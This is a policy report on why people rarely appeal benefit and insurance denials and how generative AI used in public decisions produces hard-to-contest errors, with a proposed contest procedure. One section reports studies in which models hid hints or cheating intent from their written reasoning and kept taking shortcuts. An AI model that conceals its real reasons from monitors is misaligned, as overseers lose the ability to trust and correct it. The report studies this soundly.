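Medicare Advantage plans are private plans within Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older and disabled people. They often require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before paying for it. Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the national figures don't show which denials involved it.

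According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, leaving more than 3.6 million unchallenged. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials, which is about 380,000 reversals, or 9% of all denials.

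The appeal figures don't show how many of the unchallenged denials were wrong, so appeals may have corrected anywhere from less than a tenth of the mistakes (if all of those denials were wrong) to nearly all of them (if none were).

There is no standard way to adjust for selection in which decisions people appeal. Success rates are sometimes higher where appeals are rarer, possibly because people then appeal only their strongest cases. This was true in part of traditional Medicare, the version run directly by the government. In 2022, people there appealed 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment and won 64% of the appeals, whereas they appealed 20% of denials for ambulance transport and won 26%. But among the large Medicare Advantage insurers, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate (1.6%) and the lowest success rate (51%).

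An audit of a random sample gives a much better estimate. The inspector general of the US health department examined 250 prior authorization denials that large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. The resulting report, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That share is far below the success rate on appeal, partly because a patient can win an appeal by supplying a document missing from the original request.

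It also suggests that appeals missed many wrong denials. In 2019, people appealed 7.5% of denials and insurers reversed more than eight in ten of those, or about 6% of all denials. Even if every reversal had corrected a wrong denial, more than half of the wrong denials would have stood. The sample was small, so this is a rough estimate.

### Why people don't appeal

DWP's *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026) reports interviews with 37 claimants, 20 of whom had not challenged their decision. Some were satisfied. Others were exhausted or thought a challenge wouldn't change anything, and some couldn't remember the letter explaining how to dispute the decision. "I don't remember seeing anything written on the letter saying you could challenge," one said. Claimants who did ask for a reconsideration described trouble printing and posting evidence, and people with anxiety found phoning to request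 one stressful.

In Social Security Scotland's survey *Client experiences of re-determinations, appeals and complaints 2024*, people who disagreed with the result of an internal review but didn't appeal were asked why. 22% said they expected to lose, 15% didn't know they could appeal and 11% thought it would be too difficult. Only 4% of the people who received the survey replied, and all of them had already challenged a decision once, so the survey probably understates how many people don't know their rights.

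Illness may leave the people with the strongest claims to disability benefits least able to pursue them. A claimant quoted in *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by the law reform charity JUSTICE, "didn't have the strength or energy to face appeal".

Some people are also afraid of losing what they already receive. CPAG's *Before you appeal a PIP decision* warns that whoever looks at an award again may reduce it. Someone who receives half of what they should may therefore sensibly decide not to challenge the decision.

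### What helps people appeal and win

Representation appears to make a large difference. In 2017 the US Government Accountability Office reported that people with a representative won disability benefits at hearings at nearly three times the rate of people without one. But lawyers in these cases usually get paid only if they win, so they have good reason to turn down weak claims. Neither this comparison nor the Northern Irish appeal figures that Law Centre NI (2026) publishes by type of representation can show how many represented winners would have lost on their own.

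Randomized trials avoid this problem, and their results are mixed. In *Randomized Evidence in Legal Assistance* (2012), Greiner and Pattanayak studied unemployment benefit appeals in which a Harvard legal aid clinic chose at random whom to offer representation. The offer had no clear effect on who won and delayed cases by about two weeks. Most claimants won either way, and many who didn't get the offer found help elsewhere. Seron, Frankel and colleagues (2001) found a large effect in New York's housing court, where judges ruled against 22% of tenants in the group offered a lawyer and 51% of the others. Representation may matter most when the other side has a lawyer or the procedure is hard to follow. Neither trial tested whether an offer of help persuades people to challenge a decision.

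Continued payment should encourage appeals too, but the evidence is thin. Scotland pays Short-term Assistance to people who challenge a decision to cut or stop their disability benefit. It replaces the lost money during the challenge, and they don't have to pay it back. Only 9% of the people in the Scottish survey knew about it, and 28% of those said it had encouraged them to ask for a review. That is about 30 people, and the survey left out everyone who had never challenged a decision.

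JUSTICE found in 2021 that Employment and Support Allowance was the only benefit in England and Wales that could be paid while a claimant appealed. Claimants couldn't get it during mandatory reconsideration, the review required before an appeal. In 2020 the High Court held that requiring these claimants to go through this review first was an unjustified obstacle to reaching a court.

Scotland has also made it easier to file a challenge. Claimants can use the form that comes with the decision letter or ask for a review by phone, according to CPAG. They have 42 days, compared with one month for PIP. If the agency hasn't decided within 56 days, they can go straight to the tribunal, whereas DWP has no deadline, as the Scottish Commission on Social Security's *Literature Review* points out.

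Nobody has isolated the effect of these changes on appeals, but good causal evidence shows that simpler letters help people claim money. For *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, Bhargava and Manoli (2015) worked with the US tax authority to write to people who had missed out on a tax credit. About 14% claimed it after a complicated notice and 23% after a simpler one. Appealing takes more effort than claiming and is less certain to succeed, so simpler letters might have a smaller effect on appeals.

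The Timms Review, a government-commissioned review of PIP published in November 2026, recommended clearer communications and help from advocates (DWP, *Timms Review recommends overhaul of disability benefits system*, 2026). The government has not yet responded.

Automatic referral removes the need to file a second time. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, it must send the case to an independent reviewer without waiting for the patient to ask. PIP claimants must lodge a new appeal. Only 34% of those who completed a reconsideration of an initial decision did so, so at least 60% of those whose award hadn't changed stopped there. Automatic referral would get their cases to a tribunal, though probably with a lower success rate than the current 65%. It wouldn't help the much larger group who never ask for a reconsideration.

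### How appeals can reveal a common fault

Even with all these improvements, many people won't appeal. An agency can still correct their decisions if it learns from those who do.

An agency should first record why each decision changed, because a code such as "decision overturned" doesn't show which other cases to check. Suppose the agency in the earlier example finds that the same missing exception explains 350 of its 800 lost appeals, and new medical evidence explains most of the others. It can then search its decision records for everyone else who met the exception. If it finds 4,000 people, it can correct five times as many decisions as the successful appeals did.

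Appeals can't reveal faults that nobody notices, so the agency also needs to check a random sample of uncontested decisions. In the example, 98,800 people didn't appeal, and the agency had wrongly refused 9,000 of them. Independent reviewers who re-decided 400 of these cases would find about 36 errors. The agency could then estimate that between 6,000 and 12,000 of the uncontested refusals were wrong. This estimate is more useful than the 67% success rate of appeals, and it requires only 400 reviews.

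An agency may not want to act on the errors it finds. Robodebt continued after hundreds of tribunal losses and led to class actions. It would therefore be better to set in advance the point at which an agency must act. For example, 20 reversals for the same reason, or an error rate above 5% in the sample, could require the agency to stop using the rule and review past cases. An outside auditor could check the count.

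The PIP case *MM* shows that one dispute can lead to a systemic remedy, but slowly. The Upper Tribunal decided the case in April 2016, and the Supreme Court's ruling in July 2019 changed how DWP assesses claims. DWP then reviewed other people's claims. The final report, *PIP administrative exercise for MM* (2026), describes the review as it stood in November 2025, more than nine years after the tribunal's decision.

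### Would easier appeals bring weak claims and delay?

Delay is already a serious problem. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that the UK tribunal for social security and child support received 46,000 appeals between April and June 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, and dealt with only 31,000. It had about 129,000 open cases, and the cases it closed had taken 37 weeks on average. In October, another 173,000 requests for reconsideration were waiting at the Department for Work and Pensions, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). Making appeals easier without adding staff would lengthen these queues, including for people with strong claims.

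There is less evidence that the extra appeals would be weak. In Medicare Advantage, the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, but insurers still reversed more than eight in ten of those appealed. If all the additional appeals had failed, the success rate would have fallen to little more than half. Insurers may have changed what they denied over those years, so this isn't proof. The UK tribunal's overall success rate stayed at 60% during the recent surge, but many of the cases it decided date from before the surge.

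Continuing to pay people while they appeal is the measure most likely to attract weak appeals, because a person can gain from appealing even if she loses. Scotland limits this by paying only people whose existing award is being cut. Deciding appeals quickly would limit the cost further.

An agency can also shorten the queue by correcting its mistakes earlier. DWP conceded 45% of appeals over award reviews after the claimants had already been through a reconsideration. Some of those claimants had sent new evidence, but a reviewer could have phoned many of them to ask for it earlier. When DWP began doing this more often in 2019, the share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23% in January to 39% in December.

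These mistakes also cost the agency money. *The cost of not getting Personal Independent Payment decisions right the first time* (2024) estimates that DWP spent £23 million to £29 million on administration for the 59,400 claims in 2019–20 that claimants won on appeal, or about £390 to £490 per claim.

Short deadlines and long forms reduce the number of appeals, but they are a poor way to screen out weak ones, because a healthy, confident person with a bad case can get through them more easily than a sick person with a good one. A tribunal could instead have a caseworker read each appeal early, ask for missing evidence and send appeals that should clearly succeed back to the agency to concede.

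## What changes when generative AI helps make a public decision?

Generative AI writes text for an official to read or sign. The text may summarize a claimant's file, set out the rules, give reasons for a decision or recommend one. In the cases documented so far, a person still formally decides. The claimant therefore has to find out both what the model contributed and whether it was wrong.

### How a model can affect a decision that an official signs

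Suppose a man quits a warehouse job because the forklifts have faulty brakes, then claims unemployment benefits. The law denies benefits to people who quit without good cause. Forty minutes into his appeal hearing, he mentions that he had reported the brakes twice.

If a model summarizes the hearing, it may leave out the two reports, and the official will read about a man who quit for no apparent reason. If a model looks up the law, it may return the general rule about quitting without the exception for good cause.

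A model that drafts the reasons for a refusal may include a claim that the applicant never raised his concerns with his employer, because that claim is common in similar refusals. If a model recommends "deny", the official starts from that outcome and may stay with it because of automation bias.

He can refute the invented sentence as soon as he reads it, and an adviser can find the missing exception in the statute. The omission from the summary is harder to discover, because he never sees the summary and the refusal letter may not mention the brakes.

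| Use | What the model does | Evidence of error | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada unemployment appeals | All four tasks | Wrong law and missed documents in testing | Agency planned to start in spring 2026 |
| UK asylum interviews | Summarizes | Specialists removed 9% of pilot summaries | Rollout reported in April 2026 |
| UK asylum policy search | Finds and summarizes country information | No published error rate | In full use |
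| Canadian immigration | Summarizes, among other tasks | One disputed refusal | In use, though the department bars it from supporting decisions |
| US police reports | Drafts an account of an incident | Individual mistakes | In use by some police forces |
| Two US federal court orders | Helped staff with research and drafting | Invented quotations and wrong parties | Judges withdrew both orders in 2025 |

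### Nevada's unemployment appeals

Nevada's employment agency holds appeal hearings over Zoom and has them transcribed. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) explains that a Google model then compares the transcript with the law and past cases and recommends a decision, which an appeals referee checks. Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* reports that the model first retrieves material from a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals. Retrieval should make the model less likely to invent law, but it can still pick the wrong passage.

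When the agency tested the tool on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed information in the documents, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said the agency had fixed both problems.

The contract requires the tool's decisions to be correct 90% of the time, as judged by state workers. If 10 out of every 100 claimants deserve to win, a tool that recommended refusing everyone would meet that standard while wrongly refusing all ten. To detect this fault, the agency would have to measure accuracy separately for people who should win and people who should lose.

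Officials said the tool could produce a ruling in five minutes, while a person takes between ten minutes and several hours. The referee's check adds 10 to 30 minutes, so AI could make a simple case slower. It could save hours in a complicated case, but partly because the referee would spend less time with the evidence.

Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the agency's award entry for the project, describes "early results" that include better consistency and decisions up to 75% faster, but gives no accuracy figure. In March 2026 the agency was still weeks away from using the tool on new appeals, so those results probably came from tests. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, describes the tool as already in use and objects that claimants can't opt out.

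### Asylum interviews in the UK

The Home Office, which decides asylum claims in the UK, has two generative AI tools. One summarizes interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. The other is a chat assistant that finds and summarizes official information about the countries people have fled. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that both use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

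The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots from May to December 2024. One pilot tested a tool that summarises transcripts. Sixty decision-makers used it in the first round and 45 in the second, while 15 worked without it in each round. They logged 334 cases with summaries and 95 without. People with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, and a check of some decisions found similar quality in both groups.

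However, technical specialists had read every summary before a decision-maker could use it, and had removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The finding about quality therefore applies only to summaries that had passed this check. If the tool made errors at the same rate in 10,000 cases, 900 people would have a defective summary, and the pilot doesn't show how many of those a busy caseworker would notice.

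Critics also point out that 23% of users surveyed were not fully confident in the summaries. This is weaker evidence, because only 26 people answered the survey, so 23% is about six people.

The pilot summaries had no references showing where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left these out to keep the tool simple, and some users said this reduced the time they saved. A caseworker who wanted to verify a summary had to search the transcript for each point, then read the rest to find out what the summary had omitted.

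In *Asylum*, a ministerial answer to a parliamentary question, Norris (2026) confirmed that the Home Office gives claimants no details of its processes or tools, including AI. Norris also wrote that the department logs every question put to the policy search tool. An auditor could use that log, but claimants who don't know about the tool have no reason to ask for its log. In another answer that day, Norris said decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding.

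Barristers advising a campaign group doubt that this is enough. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026) argues that the tools can filter out facts that matter to a claim, and that the Home Office has a heightened duty under *Tameside* to investigate the tools' accuracy. The argument is plausible, particularly given the 9% figure, but it is a legal opinion for one side, not a court ruling.

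Outsiders can't easily check how the Home Office evaluated the pilots, because it refused to release more information. The Information Commissioner upheld the refusal in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026).

Even the summary tool's start date is unclear. Tapp (2026) said in *Asylum* on 20 April that the full rollout was due that month, and Norris said on 28 April that the tool was not yet fully operational. Alsherif and Deen wrote in June that the rollout had taken place in April.

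### A refusal and a phantom quotation in Canada

In February 2026, Canada refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist doing research at McMaster University. The refusal letter said that her job duties didn't match the occupation she had applied under, but the duties it described weren't hers (Powell, 2026). According to a Toronto Star report quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, a disclaimer in the letter stated that generative AI had supported the processing of her application, that an officer had verified all generated content, and that AI had not made or recommended the decision.

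Adé's lawyer believes that AI invented the duties, but an officer could have copied them from someone else's file. Adé doesn't need to prove that AI invented them to show that the refusal rests on a job she didn't do. If the lawyer is right, the officer missed a mistake during verification that anyone could have found by comparing the letter with her application.

The immigration department's position is confusing. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), from the same month, states that the department doesn't allow generative AI "in support of decision-making on client applications", but also lists "generative AI for creating summaries" among the department's uses. Both statements can be true only if the summaries aren't used in decisions, or if the department doesn't count reading a summary before deciding as support.

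IRCC now sends the officer's decision notes with refusal letters, according to its *Explaining application refusals* (2025). This should help people find invented facts. But the notes record the officer's explanation, and may not include a summary that the officer read first.

A later Canadian case shows that a person can win without knowing whether AI was involved. In 2024 a refugee board stripped a man named Horvath of his refugee status. It relied on a quotation attributed to the Federal Court, which said that harassment is a serious crime for this purpose, but the court had never written those words. A judge sent the case back to the board on 3 November 2026. *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that nobody raised AI in court, that Horvath's lawyer suspects carelessness rather than AI, and that the board tells its members not to use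 AI for decisions.

The judge wrote that he would have overlooked a missing citation for a real ruling, or an accurate paraphrase. The false quotation mattered because it answered the main question in the case. The same approach would work against an AI-drafted decision, as long as the error appears in the reasons.

### Court orders and police reports

The evidence of AI use is stronger in two American cases. In July 2025 a federal judge, Henry Wingate, temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programs in public schools. His order named parties who weren't in the case, cited declarations from four people with no connection to it and misquoted the law, according to MeriTalk. An order by Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, contained quotations that didn't exist.

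ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that both judges withdrew their orders after litigants pointed out the errors. The judges later admitted that an intern had used ChatGPT for research in Neals's case and that a law clerk had used Perplexity, a similar tool, in Wingate's, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit AI Use After Rulings Are Flagged* (2025). In letters described in Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025), they said that neither order had gone through their usual review.

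The litigants caught these errors quickly because they knew the record and could look up the quotations. A benefits claimant without a lawyer would recognize the wrong job or the wrong name, but probably not an invented precedent. Senator Chuck Grassley also asked the judges to put their original orders back on the public record, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Without the originals, nobody could compare the two versions.

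Prosecutors use police reports to decide on charges, and most defendants plead guilty without a trial. Axon's Draft One software turns audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report for the officer to edit and sign. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that the software didn't keep the original draft. An Axon manager had said the company wanted to avoid "disclosure headaches".

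Since January 2026, California has required police to disclose when AI helped write a report and to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the report. If a report says that a man threatened an officer and he denies it, his lawyer needs that draft to tell whether the officer wrote the sentence or AI wrote it and the officer didn't delete it.

When police in Heber City, Utah, tested AI software that writes police reports, one report said an officer had turned into a frog. The software had picked up a Disney film playing in the background. A report that attributed a threat to the wrong person in the room would be more dangerous because it would look normal.

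### Why the same file can produce different text

Robodebt made the same mistake for everyone in the same position, so one person's corrected calculation could expose the fault. A generative model may make a mistake in one case and not in an identical one. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) repeatedly put 500 questions from real court cases to several models, using settings meant to minimize randomness. GPT-4o was inconsistent about who should win on 43% of the questions. The questions were hard, and newer models may be steadier, but GPT-4o is the model behind the British asylum tools.

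An agency can't defend a bad summary by producing a good one later. The claimant needs the text that the official read. One bad output also doesn't prove that the tool treats everyone badly, which makes it harder to argue for a systemic remedy.

Omissions can also follow a pattern that no single case reveals. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) compared model-written summaries of the care records of 617 older people in England with summaries of the same records with the person's gender swapped. Google's Gemma model tended to describe men's health problems more directly and to understate women's. In one pair, it mentioned a man's "complex medical history" and poor mobility but described the otherwise identical woman as independent despite her limitations. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. A council that chose Gemma could therefore make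 older women's needs look smaller, even if each summary seemed reasonable on its own.

The claimant's wording can also affect the decision. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues asked models to decide hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a statement by the defendant. The models convicted 69% of defendants who spoke African American English and 62% of those who expressed the same meaning in standard English. Those models are old, and no real court decides cases this way. But people appealing a benefits decision also describe their circumstances in their own words, often in a second language.

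The prompt, meaning the instructions given to a model, can also affect a decision. Suppose a model summarizes an interview with an asylum seeker. A prompt to highlight inconsistent dates would give the official more reasons to disbelieve her than a prompt to summarize what she fears. The prompt in effect sets what counts as important, much as a policy manual does.

The Home Office has refused to publish the prompt for its summary tool. English courts have objected to secret policies before. In *Lumba* (2011), the UK Supreme Court ruled against the Home Office for detaining foreign prisoners under an unpublished policy that contradicted its published one. It isn't clear that a court would treat a prompt as a policy, but the argument for doing so is stronger if the prompt specifies which facts the model should leave out.

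Agencies and their suppliers can also change a system in ways the public can't see. Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment* warns that a new model version or a revised prompt could alter the summaries unnoticed. The Home Office's pilot figures date from 2024, and the tool caseworkers use may have got better or worse since then.

### Do the reasons a model gives explain its answer?

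An official who asks a model why it recommended a refusal will get a fluent answer. Several experiments have tested whether such answers reflect what produced the model's output.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, the researchers checked whether it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

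In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether river B is longer than river A. Models sometimes answered "yes" to both and gave a different plausible argument each time. This happened on 13% of pairs for one small model, but on well under 1% for the best model.

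Training can make the problem worse. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model for writing in its reasoning that it planned to cheat on coding tasks (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025). The model learned to hide its intent but kept cheating.

Google described a similar effect in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, it had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

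An agency could make the same mistake if it trained a model to write refusal letters that survive appeal. The letters might leave out dubious reasons that still influence the recommendations. But Google's figures don't mean that 36% of AI-drafted letters would hide their real basis. Its model wasn't deciding benefit claims, the higher figure came from a run with a known error, and a model's working notes are different from a letter to a claimant.

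The reasons people give for their decisions have a similar weakness. The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and nobody can check whether that was true. It is easier to test whether a fact affected a model's output, because an expert can change that fact and run the model again.

To test whether nationality affects a decision, a reviewer can change the claimant's nationality and compare the results. A single comparison works well for a fixed scoring formula, but it can be misleading for a generative model, which may give different recommendations on the same claim. Suppose a model recommends refusing a claim in 30% of runs when the claimant has one nationality and in 45% when the claimant has another. If the reviewer runs each version once, there is a 52% chance that both will give the same recommendation, and she might conclude that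 nationality made no difference. A hundred runs of each version would probably reveal the gap.

Whether a model's reasons are faithful matters less when the law gives the claimant a full rehearing. The man who quit his job has to show a tribunal that the brakes were faulty and that he reported them, whatever led the model to recommend a refusal. Faithfulness matters more in judicial review, where an improper reason can make a decision unlawful.

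### When the claimant uses AI

Generative AI can also help people contest decisions. A chatbot can pick out the deadline in a letter, translate the letter, list the evidence to look for and draft an appeal at no cost. *For those with criminal records, AI is breaking down barriers to employment* (Hsu, 2026) describes an AI-powered app from Rasa Legal that helps eligible people in the United States clear their criminal records. Clearing a record is different from appealing a decision, but many of the obstacles are the same: people don't know that they qualify, and lawyers are expensive.

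Generative AI doesn't always give people good help with their legal claims. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of court cases involving AI-invented material, and many of its hundreds of entries concern people without lawyers. In Australia, Branden Deysel used ChatGPT to prepare a claim over his dismissal and filed it about two and a half years late. The Fair Work Commission, which hears workplace disputes, dismissed the claim in 2025 as hopeless. The commission's president, Adam Hatcher, has since linked a steep rise in its caseload to AI.

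More appeals could still be a good thing. In the earlier example of an agency's refusals, 1,000 wrongly refused people appealed and 800 won, while 200 rightly refused people appealed and lost. Suppose AI increases the first group to 2,000, with 80% still winning, and the second to 5,000, with all still losing. The tribunal corrects 1,600 wrong decisions instead of 800, but its caseload grows from 1,200 to 7,000 and the overall success rate falls from 67% to 23%.

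Twice as many wronged people would get their money, but officials might still cite the lower success rate as proof that AI produces worthless appeals. The delay would do real harm, including to the people who were wronged. In 2026, the UK's social security tribunal was already receiving far more appeals than it could decide, but its statistics don't show how many people used AI to write their appeals.

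Using generative AI to improve an application can also arouse suspicion. *AI Reshaping Canada's Immigration Fraud Battle* (Alota, 2026) reports that Canada's immigration department confirmed that applicants increasingly use generative AI for letters, forms and personal narratives. The department also confirmed that it had found AI-generated fraud, but didn't say how many cases. Officers receive guidance on spotting irregularities in AI-generated documents. An honest applicant who used a chatbot to improve her English could suffer if an officer treats polished writing as a sign of fraud, or if the chatbot adds a detail that she doesn't notice.

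### Are models more consistent than officials?

How we judge a model's errors depends partly on how well people make the same decisions. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, found that Colombian asylum seekers in Miami's immigration court had an 88% chance of winning before one judge and 5% before another. Differences between the cases are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

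Models have done well in some experiments on applying the law. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a legal problem about a car accident that researchers had earlier given to US federal judges. The model reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so about half the time. In an earlier experiment by Posner and Saran, GPT-4o followed precedent and wasn't swayed by whether a defendant was sympathetic, whereas judges had tended to do the opposite.

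This is good evidence that a model can apply a clear rule more consistently than a person, and a reason to take Nevada's hopes for its tool seriously. It is weaker evidence for decisions that depend on discretion, because a judge may have a good reason to depart from the strict rule. For example, the Dutch district judges who tried to soften the all-or-nothing rule on childcare benefits would have scored badly on such a test.

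The experiments also gave the judges and the models the same short, complete statement of the facts. In an asylum claim, much of the work is establishing the facts from a long interview. A model that applies the law perfectly will still get the case wrong if the summary it receives leaves out why the person fled.

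## How should contest procedures be built for decisions that use generative AI?

An invented case can show what a good procedure has to do. Helen has epilepsy and receives a disability benefit of $900 a month. By law, it goes to people who need someone with them on most days to stay safe. When she applies to renew it, her medical file is 640 pages long. On page 212, a clinic note from 2024 says that medication controls her seizures. On page 598, her neurologist writes in a letter that the seizures came back this spring and now happen four or five days a week.

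The agency's model writes a two-page summary that leaves out the neurologist's letter. It then drafts reasons for a refusal, stating that Helen's seizures are under control and so she can manage alone. An official reads the summary, softens the wording and signs. Her payments will stop in 30 days.

Agencies have considered tools much like this one. The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025) says one American claimant's medical records can exceed 1,000 pages, much of it repeated from earlier visits. The US Social Security Administration told the academy's task force that it might use generative AI to help write decisions. According to The Independent, the DWP in the UK shelved Aigent, a prototype that summarized evidence for PIP decision letters.

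### What the refusal letter should disclose

Helen's refusal letter should state that an AI model summarized her file and drafted the reasons, and that an official made the decision. It should also list the medical documents the summary drew on. She would probably notice at once that her neurologist's letter was missing, without knowing anything about the model. The refusal letter should explain how to get the summary and her file for free, and how to ask for a review.

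RIMPA (2026), a records management association, reports that a review by Australia's information commissioner found that only 17% of agencies clearly disclosed their use of automated decision-making. Another 9% were probably using it without disclosing it.

Some agencies may not count a summary as automated decision-making. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's March 2026 guidance defines the term to include generating "a summary or preliminary assessment" for an official. That definition would cover Helen's case, but the guidance is for people who draft laws and gives her no right to notice.

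### What the agency should store

| Part of the decision record | What a reviewer could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Source documents, as the model received them | Whether the neurologist's letter reached the model in readable form |
| Instructions to the model | Whether the agency told it to ignore some kinds of document |
| Rules it retrieved | Whether it had the "on most days" test |
| Model version and settings | Which other cases used the same setup |
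| Every output, including discarded drafts | Whether an earlier summary mentioned the letter |
| The official's edits | What the official changed or left alone |

Without all of this, the agency can't tell why the letter disappeared. The scanner may have produced an unreadable page, the instructions may have favored older clinic notes, or the model may have missed the letter. Each cause requires a different fix and affects a different group of claimants.

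Australian guidance already covers much of what the table lists. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies*, updated in June 2025, requires agencies to keep AI outputs that they rely on to support decisions. They may also need to keep the prompts and inputs. An agency that can't keep the ones it needs as evidence may have to reconsider using AI for the task. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025) adds that officials may edit a statement of reasons but must not be able to alter the audit trail behind it.

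American guidance on AI records leaves a gap. In August 2026, the US National Archives and Records Administration sent agencies a memo, *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Under the memo, relying on AI material in a decision is one factor that makes it a federal record. But agencies may destroy an "intermediary" record, meaning one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. A benefits agency might put Helen's summary in that category and delete it once the official has signed the refusal.

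Other parts of the memo support the opposite reading, since agencies' records policies must protect the legal and financial rights of the people affected. NARA could resolve the question by ruling that any records an official read before deciding someone's claim are not intermediary.

### Why running the model again isn't enough

Software that applies fixed rules can reproduce an old decision if the agency keeps the old version, but a generative model may not.

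Suppose the model leaves out the neurologist's letter in one run out of five. If the agency runs it once more during Helen's review, the new summary has an 80% chance of including the letter. The agency might then tell her, wrongly, that the official had known about her seizures. Even if the new summary were identical to the original, it wouldn't show what the official had edited.

The agency should therefore reconstruct the decision from what it stored. Rerunning the model is still useful for measuring how often the fault occurs. In 100 runs on Helen's file, the letter would go missing about 20 times.

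### Checking the reasons against the file and the law

An official could check the draft reasons by finding the page that supports each statement. This would catch an invented fact, but it wouldn't help Helen, because the statement that medication controls her seizures does appear on page 212. The official also has to look for evidence against the refusal, starting with the most recent letters from specialists.

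The draft also applies the wrong legal test. It states that Helen can manage alone, but the legal test is whether she needs someone with her on most days, so a person who is safe alone two days a week still qualifies.

According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, a statement of reasons should normally give the findings of fact, weigh the evidence and explain why the decision is better than the alternatives. To explain why the 2024 note outweighed newer evidence, the official would have had to look for such evidence. An explanation generated by the model for its suggested refusal is not a substitute for the official's statement of reasons.

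### The review

Helen asks for a review, and her payments continue until it ends. If the review takes two months and she loses, the agency will have paid her $1,800 she wasn't entitled to. If her payments stopped during the review, she might have to let her carer go, even if she later won. First-time applicants have no payments to protect, so they would need an interim payment or a faster hearing.

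The agency should have to prove how it reached the decision. If it has deleted the summary, the reviewer should presume that the official never saw the neurologist's letter. The agency is also taking away a benefit it had already granted, so it should have to prove that Helen no longer qualifies. A new applicant would still have to supply medical evidence, but would not have to show what went wrong inside the agency.

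The reviewer should be someone new to the case who reads the medical file before the summary, to reduce the risk of automation bias. The reviewer should also be able to restore the benefit, with any arrears, instead of asking the first official to reconsider. If Helen still loses, she should be able to go to an independent tribunal.

Australia's new disability law may make automated decisions harder to contest. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026) analyzed the bill as the government introduced it. That version let computer programs make NDIS decisions that involve discretion. It also created a power to replace those decisions, but only the head of the agency could use it. The head could not delegate the power to staff and did not have to consider every request.

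Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026, according to NDIS (2026). Weisenberger (2026), in *Robodebt encore?*, reports that the law lets a computer program make decisions and removes the right of appeal. The claim about appeals looks too strong, because the original bill stated that the new power did not limit existing rights of review. Brennan and colleagues worried more narrowly that people might lose internal review in practice, because the head of the agency can't review his or her own decisions.

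### Finding other people with the same fault

Helen wins her appeal, and the reviewer finds that the model tends to skip scanned letters near the end of long files. The agency made 12,000 decisions with the same version of the model and the same instructions, so it compares the list of documents in each file with the stored summary. It finds 900 summaries that don't mention a recent letter from a specialist. Staff read those letters and find that 150 contradict the reasons for a refusal. Those 150 people get a new decision without having to appeal.

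This search works only if the agency has kept the old summaries, since new ones might include the missing letters.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to plan for large-scale errors before launching a system, with options that range from suspending decisions to waiving debts. Brennan and colleagues would also require agencies to notify everyone affected by an error, which matters for claimants whose cases the agency can't reopen without new evidence from them.

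Past failures support every part of this procedure, but much of how it applies to generative AI is inferred, and nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

| Safeguard | Past failure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
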